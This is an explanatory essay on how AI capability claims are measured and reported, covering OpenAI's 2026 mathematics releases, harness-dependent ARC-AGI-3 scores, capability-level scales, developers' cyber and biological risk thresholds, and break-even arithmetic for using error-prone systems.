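Suppose a system makes ten attempts at each of 100 open problems. It solves 30 of the problems at least once, and 60 of its 1,000 attempts are correct. One mathematician reports that it solves 30% of the problems. A colleague who read all the answers reports that it is wrong 94% of the time. Both are right, because the first counts problems solved within ten attempts and the second counts individual attempts. Once they notice this, they can argue about what they actually disagree on, such as whether solving 30 problems is worth reading 940 wrong proofs.

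Filling in the blanks also makes a claim possible to refute. "AI will transform mathematics" is compatible with almost any test result, but the middle claim in the table would be hard to defend if the named system solved only ten of the next hundred suitable problems.

### What announcements leave out

Most public evidence about these claims comes from announcements, not controlled tests. Tao complains that companies often leave out their failures, how many attempts they made, how much people helped, how much computing they used and how much of the answer was already in earlier literature.

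Nobody can work out a success rate without knowing the number of attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems on which, the company said, nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. In *1st August 2026*, the programmer Willison (2026) understood the cost to be under $2,000 per problem, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving. The success rate would be 100% if OpenAI tried only those ten problems, but 2% if it tried 500. Spending the same amount on each of 500 problems would bring the cost per solution to as much as $100,000.

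The number of attempts matters even to someone who cares only about the successes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. If a system produces ten correct answers in 20 attempts, the checker will probably accept no wrong answers. If it produces ten correct answers in 1,000 attempts, the checker will also accept about 20 of the 990 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the accepted answers will be wrong. A reader who sees only the accepted answers cannot tell these cases apart.

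When a company doesn't mention human help, readers credit the system with the team's work. People may choose a promising problem, suggest a method, throw away bad attempts or repair a gap. OpenAI was fairly open about this in August, when it said that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that the system had generated the mathematical arguments.

Leaving out the computing cost makes a result look easier to repeat than it is. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI spent some $15 million on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI has denied their allegations about its conduct. If the figure is even roughly right, the proof was good evidence of what a very rich company could do, but not of what a university department could.

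Contamination is the presence of a problem's answer in training data or in sources the model can look up. It can make finding an existing answer look like discovering a new one, as happened with the Erdős problems in October 2025. Mathematicians may also unwittingly supply information when they use a company's models, a possibility Buckmaster raised in ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. A proof that drew on such information could still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence of how well the model does on problems that nobody has started to solve.

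All four omissions tend to make a claim look stronger than its evidence. Even so, a single sound proof of a new theorem shows that the system can produce such a proof under some conditions, and readers need the missing facts to learn which conditions.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model that had produced its Navier–Stokes proof. This time the number of problems posed was also known, roughly 4,000. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so the family count is a better guide than the manuscript count to how many problems the work covers.

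Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, which may understate the share of problems the model solved. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts cover only results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. The model may also have solved problems that the company thought too minor to include.

The 9% rate could also be lower, depending on what counts as solved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) describes all 372 problems as solved. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that OpenAI itself claimed full solutions to only 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. The paper also compares the 9% with a rate of 45% from an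 earlier OpenAI announcement. Readers can't tell whether the model did worse in October or faced harder questions without knowing which problems each figure covers.

#### How OpenAI chose the problems

Once OpenAI's models could handle questions like those in school Olympiads, the company built new test sets from unsolved problems in the hardest areas of research, ČT24 reports, citing The New York Times. The model then worked through these sets, and employees picked out the results that seemed most important, according to CHIP's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026).

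It is less clear who thought of the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model had posed some of them itself, because these seemed too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have come up with them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the 4,000 problems may include many that suited the model. Its success rate on them would then be a poor guide to how it would do on a problem a mathematician brought to it.

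#### Cost and supervision

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the public can buy. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this costs $100 to $1,000 per result.

This price per published result leaves out the failed attempts. If those used as much computing as the successful ones, spreading the cost of all 4,000 attempts over the 372 families would multiply the price by almost eleven, to between about $1,100 and $10,800. That would still be cheap for a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades, though it does not include the time they now need to check the answer.

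OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. thezvi (2026) quotes part of the prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. If this account is accurate, people gave very little help with the proofs themselves, and a greater effort might have solved more of the problems. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating claims of single-prompt solutions as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

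Two of the most prominent results did not follow the standard procedure. One proves a case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem in geometry. The other concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model's proof rules out zeros in part of the region that has none if the Riemann hypothesis is true. People also edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read, The Free Press Journal reports. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the three-hour average as the computing time for the zeta proof.

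#### How much of it is correct

Published counts of the Lean proofs differ. Infobae reports the repository's own figure as about 42% of the 372 main results, or roughly 156. Hindustan Times reports 127 solved problems, which is 34% of the 372 but 54% of the 234 for which OpenAI claims a full solution. The counts may come from different days, because OpenAI said it would add formalisations as it obtained them. On either count, most of the main results had no complete machine-checked proof.

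Famous problems fared slightly better. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 families chosen for the prominence of their problems and labelled 19 as having a formalised main result. Xie based these labels on the contents of the files and did not run any of the Lean code. The repository's own catalogue of formalisations marked their review status "unchecked".

Some manuscripts also depend on others in the release. One claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same collection. An error in either could invalidate it. Xie lists the claim as having no Lean proof.

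Something similar happened within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs in some and correcting or clarifying statements in others. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, according to thezvi. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae says that outside experts detected the error.

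Those 17 manuscripts make up about 2% of the release, but that is not an error rate, because nobody could have read more than a small part of the release in a day. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, and some to contain errors that might be serious. A result with a checked Lean proof therefore deserves much more credence than one without.

The last blank in Tao's template also covers more than correctness. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age, a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and, as a journal editor, would have binned it. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's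 work better than before. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the day of the release began a new era for mathematics. Bauerschmidt and Douglas could both be right, because a badly written paper can contain a proof that changes its field.

#### What OpenAI did not disclose

The biggest omission is that OpenAI has not said which of the roughly 4,000 problems its model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell whether it struggled in particular fields or with particular kinds of question. Sutherland argued that open science requires publishing those problems too.

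An independent advisory group, which OpenAI consulted on the release, had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave an average for the computing but no figure for each problem, and did not name the model. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. Leech and colleagues say it also released the prompts for those ten, but International Business Times, citing Scientific American, says it published none. Either way, the prompts for almost all of the results are unpublished.

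OpenAI disclosed much less about a result it announced on 26 October. It said its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the mathematical basis of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders could not check the proof or how the model had found it, so the announcement added little to the evidence about what the system could do.

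#### What follows from the release

The October release is strong evidence that at least one AI system could settle research-level open problems in many fields by then. Even if every result without a Lean proof were wrong, more than a hundred would remain, provided their formal statements match the intended ones. If OpenAI's account of its procedure is accurate, the system did this cheaply and with little human help, so the release supports a claim that is much stronger in most respects than the table's weak column.

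The release does not show that a mathematician who brings the model a problem has a 9% chance of getting a solution. That figure would apply only if the problem resembled the 4,000 that OpenAI posed, and nobody outside the company knows what most of them were. The release also can't support a comparison between fields, because a field with many published solutions may be one where the model is strong or one from which OpenAI drew many problems. And because the model was unreleased, the results did not measure what other people could do with the tools they had that month.

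### One model with two scores

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that had released the test in March, published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing. People can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so Astra's score of 62.7% is not the share of games it finished.

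A long game can produce a longer record of moves and results than a model can take in at once. The harness controls which parts of the record the model receives at each step and which parts it shortens or drops. This is called context management. If the harness drops the move that revealed what a switch does, the model may have to use more moves to find out again.

The foundation obtained 62.7% with its Standard harness, which does not favour any developer's model, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), an article in The Next Web, explained that the 37-point difference came from the change of harness, not from progress by the model over time.

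The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with a rival, and the foundation treats it as the like-for-like score. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's Standard score would credit the model with the effect of OpenAI's software, and the rival might improve just as much with its own developer's software. The 99.9% is more useful to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's context management, because it measures that combination. But it covers only these games, and the same software might help much less with other work.

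OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it scores too close to the maximum for the test to measure further improvement. This is true with the Provider Adapter harness but not with the Standard one. The choice of harness hardly matters for judging whether AI models had improved at such games since March, because the best score when the test came out was about 0.5%.

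## Scales that name the levels in between

Tao's template produces exact claims, but a claim with eight entries is too long for a headline or a regulation. Companies, researchers and governments often use scales with a few named levels instead. These scales are convenient only if people can agree on where a given system belongs, which is hard to do.

Imagine a system that reads a page of algebra and marks the first line that does not follow from the lines above it. In a test on 1,000 pages, half of which contain an error, it finds 97% of the errors and wrongly objects to 2% of the correct pages. But when asked to prove a statement that nobody has proved before, it produces nothing of value. Its level depends heavily on the scale used.

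### Levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known scale in November 2023. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Narrow systems do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general ones handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

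| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not rated | calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | smart speakers |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | grammar checkers |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue |
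| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so an evaluator would compare an English-writing system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. To rate the algebra checker, the evaluator would give the same 1,000 pages to a sample of people who know algebra. Suppose these people raise as few false alarms as the system does, and the median person finds 88% of the errors, someone at the 90th percentile 96%, and someone at the 99th percentile 99%. The checker is then an Expert narrow system. If the evaluator counts only professional mathematicians as skilled, and their median is 98%, the checker drops to Emerging.

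The system's design can also affect its rating, although Morris and colleagues want to rate capabilities and ignore the processes behind them. They put calculator software at Level 0, so an evaluator might also put the checker there if it were conventional algebra software, however many errors it found. The checker arguably counts as Emerging at proving new theorems even though it proves none, because an unskilled human proves none either.

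A general rating depends on performance across most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at most other tasks, and therefore Emerging overall. They recommended that developers publish this mixture of levels along with each model. They expected the share of tasks a system must pass to be very high but probably below 100%. But they did not set that share or list the tasks, so nobody can calculate a general rating. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, found that existing tests still lacked robust human comparisons.

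Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also objected to dividing systems into narrow and general, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They proposed five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Mathematics has plenty of cases between narrow and general. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, describe AlphaGeometry2, which solves Olympiad geometry problems at gold-medal standard but whose design would need substantial changes to work in other fields. A system that handled every branch of mathematics and nothing else would be much broader, yet both would count as narrow.

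A level on this scale does not automatically determine any decision. Morris and colleagues describe risks that may appear at each level, and they rate autonomy on a separate scale that runs from work people do entirely themselves to a fully autonomous agent. A more capable system makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. Level numbers also mean different things on different scales. Fortune (2024) contrasted DeepMind's levels with a five-tier ladder from OpenAI, whose top tier is AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

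### The OECD's indicators

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy organisation, released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They cover nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity and vision, with five levels for each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at Level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

The panel used formal tests and competitions where they existed. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that many abilities have no test that gives comparable results for people and machines, so experts used their own judgement for those. It also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert.

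The algebra checker would probably reach Level 2 for problem solving on the OECD's scale. *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives that rating to symbolic systems, which follow explicit logical rules, even though they are superhuman in narrow fields such as planning deliveries. If the checker outperformed every human at checking algebra, it would be at Level 5 on DeepMind's narrow scale but still at Level 2 on the OECD's. Both ratings are defensible, because DeepMind's researchers compare a narrow system with people doing the same task, while the OECD compares it with everything people do when they solve problems.

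The OECD's experts placed the leading systems at Level 2 or 3 for all nine abilities. The OECD describes this clustering as an indirect result of how it built the scales. Its experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so the best systems were bound to end up in the middle. The ratings therefore don't show that AI was about halfway to human ability.

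The levels are also not fully consistent across abilities. Language models often state invented facts with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. On the knowledge scale, systems stop doing this at Level 5, but on the metacognition scale they can critically evaluate their own knowledge at Level 3. The OECD says it may need to harmonise these descriptions. It is also unclear how much of a level a system must meet, since one chapter requires most aspects and another requires all of them.

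In 2026 the OECD compared the indicators with the requirements of different occupations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* explains that a smaller gap between AI's levels and a job's requirements suggests that AI could affect the job more. The ratings published in 2025 describe AI in November 2024, before any of the research results in mathematics discussed above, so comparisons based on them would make some gaps look too wide today.

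### Rating the task as well as the system

A different approach is to rate each question by what it demands and then work out which demands a system can meet. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) call their version ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It has 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and its top level currently covers everything from 5 up.

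The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. They then ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand. For each scale, they used only questions on which no other demand was rated higher, so the demand being measured was probably what made the questions hard.

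They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a question with demand *d* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*))),

where *a* is the model's ability and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *d* equals *a*, the chance is one half, so a model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If the algebra checker has *a* = 4 for quantitative reasoning and *k* = 1.5, it succeeds on about 95% of questions at level 2 and 18% at level 5.

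An ability estimated this way depends much less on the mix of questions than a test score does. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions could push its score below 40% but would leave its ability at 4.3.

ADeLe can also represent the difference between checking and proving. The checker would score high on logical and quantitative reasoning and probably low on forming new concepts and abstractions. Checking an expansion of brackets requires little concept formation, while finding a new proof may require a great deal, so the checker's profile would predict success at the first task and failure at the second. Length has a separate scale, called volume. Ten easy additions that must all be right are harder than one, but they need no better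 grasp of arithmetic. Likewise, a fifty-line page of algebra may be hard for the checker only because there are more chances to make a mistake.

To test such predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. When they compared a question the model had answered correctly with one it had not, the program gave the first a better chance about 84% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for kinds of task left out of the training data and 75% when they left out entire tests. A language model trained to predict from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new ones. The demand ratings are therefore most useful for unfamiliar work, though predictions for any single question remain far from certain.

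ADeLe would need harder questions and finer divisions at the upper end to assess the strongest systems of 2026. The best models in the study, which are now old, still succeeded well above 0% of the time at level 5, and the top band could include both an obscure exercise and a famous open problem. A user could apply the ratings to choose between models or to send risky questions to a person, but no institution is required to act on them.

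### Autonomy and novelty in mathematics

In February 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels for mathematical results in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, their paper on the Aletheia system. Each result gets a letter for who did the work and a number for how new it is. The letter is H for mainly human work, C for a collaboration and A for essentially autonomous AI work. The number is 0 for negligible novelty, 1 for minor novelty, 2 for publishable research, 3 for a major advance and 4 for a landmark breakthrough.

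These levels rate results, so the algebra checker has no level of its own. If a mathematician proved a famous conjecture and the checker caught a slip in the proof, the result might be H4, but treating that as the checker's rating would greatly overrate it. If the checker confirmed a page of known algebra without help, the result would be A0, which would underrate the checker.

Feng and colleagues gave a rating of A2 to a paper on eigenweights, a set of constants in number theory. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia did everything from understanding the problem to the final calculations. Aletheia also helped identify existing solutions to nine Erdős problems. The team claimed no results at level 3 or 4. They proposed publishing each result with a card that records the important exchanges between people and the AI system, so that readers can judge a claim of autonomy.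 Specialists still have to judge novelty, as they do when a journal decides what to publish.

"Autonomous" has several meanings. Aletheia solved the eigenweights problem on its own, but DeepMind's researchers had given it the problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes this from a system that pursues whatever it finds interesting, possibly in directions that bore human mathematicians. Autonomy also depends on how much a system is given at the start. The paper describes a hypothetical "MathZero" that receives only the foundations of mathematics and has to rediscover the rest.

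Other scales define the highest level differently. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), it is a "research associate", which takes a researcher's idea and plan and works on them for hours or days. The same system would be at Level 4 on the five-level scale in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a mathematical AI model, because Level 5 is for systems that also choose their research objectives.

### OpenAI's cyber levels

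AI developers also use levels to decide how to handle dangerous abilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In cybersecurity, a High model removes a bottleneck that currently limits attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. The framework names no level below High, so it classes both the algebra checker and a fairly good assistant for security staff as below the threshold.

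OpenAI runs or commissions the tests, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*.

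OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, but the Critical rating changed how it did so. Only a small group of testers was to get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

A company that wants to advertise an Expert system has to show that it performs at that level. A precautionary rule reverses this usual burden of proof, because the company must show that its model does not perform at that level to avoid restrictions.

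### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for help with chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with only basic technical training obtain and use non-novel weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, and the people receiving help may be a team with expert support.

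Anthropic itself judges the evidence, which includes tests of relevant knowledge, assessments by outside specialists and comparisons of people working with and without a model. A laboratory trial with novices would be the most direct evidence for CB-1, but the only randomised trial used models from mid-2025.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. Both findings can be true because CB-2 is a threshold for novel weapons, and a model can give a capable team a lot of help without reaching it. But a reader who learned only that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 might think it posed little danger in capable hands.

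Anthropic responds to dangerous capabilities with safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, and publishes reports on the remaining risk. In February 2026, it rewrote its policy and made the consequences of reaching these capabilities less strict. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

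### Interns, researchers and work that Claude leads

Both companies also measure how much of their own research AI can do. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set goals of an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An automated researcher would carry out larger projects on its own.

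OpenAI based the announcement on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. This fits the word "intern", since interns need supervision, but it falls well short of an automated researcher. The algebra checker also does well-defined work, but it would not qualify because a skilled person can check a page in minutes.

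The milestone is a research goal with no safeguards attached. The Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to separate levels for AI that improves AI. In the 2025 version, a High model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. An intern sounds less capable than that, but OpenAI defined the intern by the length of its tasks and the High level by its effect on the staff, so the two are hard to compare.

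In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a piece of work if it does most of the directing while people supervise. The algebra checker would add nothing to this figure, even if every project at the company used it.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. Any such percentage also depends on how the evaluator divides the work into jobs. If Claude leads nine one-hour jobs and a person leads one job of 27 hours, Claude leads 90% of the jobs but only 25% of the hours.

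### Cut-offs, averages and self-assessment

Every cut-off on these scales is partly arbitrary. With the first set of figures above, an algebra checker that found 96.1% of the errors would be rated Expert and one that found 95.9% would be rated Competent, though nobody using them would notice the difference. Some authors prefer to start a new level where the kind of work changes. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) has a scale for formalisation on which a system at Level 3 can fill in what a prose proof leaves out, one at Level 4 can correct itself when its input is wrong or inconsistent, and one at Level 5 can invent definitions that make proofs simpler. These boundaries are easier to justify than percentiles, but someone still has to decide how often the system must succeed.

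The main defence of cut-offs is that decisions need them. The law has to set a minimum driving age, even though nobody becomes a safe driver on a particular birthday. A developer also has to either add a safeguard or leave it out, even when the evidence is a matter of degree. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability with probability *p*, and a safeguard costing *C* would prevent harm costing *H*. The safeguard is worth having if *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. If the harm would cost 50 times as much as the safeguard, a probability of just over 2% is enough. This is a good reason to act when a company merely cannot rule out a dangerous capability, and it also means that the right cut-off for one decision may be wrong for another.

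Averaging is easier to avoid, by rating each kind of work separately. In *ZGCM-1*, the core contributors rated AI's autonomy in each part of their own project. They gave Level 4 to operational work such as running experiments, but never more than Level 3 to designing the model's architecture or its learning algorithm. They concluded that one level for the whole project would be misleading. Safety frameworks sensibly rate each danger separately, so that a model's weakness at other tasks cannot offset its skill at breaking into computers. Anthropic's 26%, by contrast, is an average. It could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of every kind of research, or that it leads nearly all the experiments and almost none of the decisions about what to study.

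Self-assessment is the hardest problem to fix. OpenAI, Anthropic and the ZGCM-1 team all rated their own systems or their own use of AI. They have a commercial reason to report impressive research abilities, and a reason to play down dangerous ones that would bring restrictions. But they have the earliest access to new models. The OECD is more independent, yet it published its November 2024 ratings only in 2025 and planned the first update for 2026. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical capability in Astra to confirming it, and a panel working at the OECD's pace could not have made that decision in time.

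Naming the test and the pass mark in advance would help too, because outsiders could then check the published results. OpenAI announced the date for its research intern almost a year ahead, but without a public test, the company itself decides whether it has succeeded.

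## When an unreliable system still saves time

To decide whether a system is worth using for a particular job, a user needs to know the success rate above which using it takes less time than doing the work by hand. A named level or a safety threshold doesn't give them enough information to decide. The break-even rate depends heavily on how long the answers take to check, so a system that fails on 80% of attempts can save time on one job, while one that fails on 40% wastes time on another.

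### The break-even success rate

Suppose a task takes *h* hours by hand. An attempt with the system costs the user *a* hours, checking the answer costs *c* hours, and the system succeeds with probability *p*. A user who tries once, and does the task by hand if the answer is wrong, spends an average of

*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*

hours. This is less than *h* when *ph* is greater than *a* + *c*, or in other words when

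*p* > (*a* + *c*)/*h*.

Here *ph* is the manual work the user can expect to avoid, and *a* + *c* is the time spent for the chance to avoid it.

The user could also keep trying until an attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, this takes 1/*p* attempts and (*a* + *c*)/*p* hours on average. That time is less than *h* under exactly the same condition as before, because a failed attempt leaves the user with the same task and the same odds of success.

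If a task takes ten hours by hand and each attempt with an AI system takes half an hour, the success rate needed to break even depends on how long checking takes. With a half-hour check, it is (0.5 + 0.5)/10, or 10%. With a six-hour check, it is 65%. A system with a 30% success rate therefore saves time with the quick check and wastes it with the slow one. With the quick check, the user needs eight hours on average if they try once and do the task by hand after a failure, or about three hours and 20 minutes if they retry until an attempt succeeds. With the slow check, the averages are 13.5 hours and nearly 22 hours.

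If an attempt and its check together take longer than doing the task yourself, even a system that always succeeds saves no time. This happens whenever the only way to check an answer is to redo the work. But Cook (2025) points out in *Automation and Validation* that verifying a solution often takes far less computation than finding one. He argues that an AI system that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if its user can identify the other 10%. Some quick checks catch only part of that 10%. An accountant can quickly confirm that the money going into a transaction equals the money coming out, but the amounts may still be in the wrong accounts.

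For an open mathematical problem, nobody knows *h*, and it may be infinite. The user can replace it with the number of hours they would be willing to spend to get a solution. If a mathematician would spend 1,000 hours to get a proof, and needs five hours to make and check each attempt, she breaks even at a success rate of 0.5%. The 1 or 2% success rate that Tao described to Patel would be high enough for her, although it would be far too low for routine office work.

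### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes a perfect checker. Real checkers pass some wrong answers, so the user has to count the damage from those answers as well as the time spent using the system.

Whether attempts are independent matters most to someone who plans to try repeatedly. Suppose the system can't solve half of the tasks and solves each of the others with probability 40% per attempt, so its average success rate is 20%. If each attempt takes one hour, including the check, the break-even rate is 10% and the first attempt is worth making. Each failure makes it more likely that the system can't solve the task. The chance that the next attempt succeeds falls to 15% after one failure, about 11% after two and 7% after three, so a fourth attempt isn't worth making. Someone who relied on the 20% average would keep trying indefinitely on the half of the tasks that the system can't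 solve.

The formula also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, which is often too pessimistic. A wrong proof may contain a usable lemma, and a translator may need only an hour to repair a bad draft. The formula also assumes that the human's own work is correct. If a colleague would have to check that work too, *h* should include the time for that check.

### The calculation in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reasoning to office work. The GDPval test, made by OpenAI, contains tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based these tasks on their own work. For each task, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. In the calculation, the success rate *p* is the model's win rate, or how often the experts rated its work better.

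On a set of 220 tasks, the professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's answer. GPT-5 produced an answer in about four and a half minutes. Its break-even rate was therefore (4.5 + 109)/404, or about 28%, and nearly all of that came from checking. The table gives the speed of an expert using each model as a multiple of the speed of an expert working alone.

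| Model | Win rate | Ignoring checks and failures | One attempt, then by hand | Attempts until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o is 327 times as fast as a professional, but an expert who gave it one attempt and then checked its work would finish later than one who worked without it. GPT-5 saved a modest amount of time, and quicker checking would have helped more than a moderately better model. Halving the review time would raise its single-attempt speedup from 1.12 to about 1.32, while adding ten percentage points to its win rate would raise it only to 1.26.

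However, beating an experienced professional is a demanding standard. When experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing answers again, they most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the human's, and rated about 29% bad or catastrophic. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of the comparisons, so at most about 18% of its answers were unfit for use. A user willing to accept all the others could expect to work about 2.2 times as fast as an unaided expert.

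Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's losing answers were catastrophic, or just under 2% of all its answers. A single attempt with GPT-5 saves an average of 44 minutes per task, but that saving would disappear if reviewers missed one in ten of the catastrophic answers and each missed answer took more than about 400 hours to put right.

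The calculation probably underestimates the value of repeated attempts, because a user who explains what is wrong with one answer is likely to get a better one next time. But it combines separate measurements, and nobody did the tasks with a model's help, so it cannot show how people would behave with one.

### Strict checks and cheap ideas

Tao argues more generally that the amount of automation people can profitably use "before it becomes slop" grows roughly in proportion to how strictly they check the results, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*.

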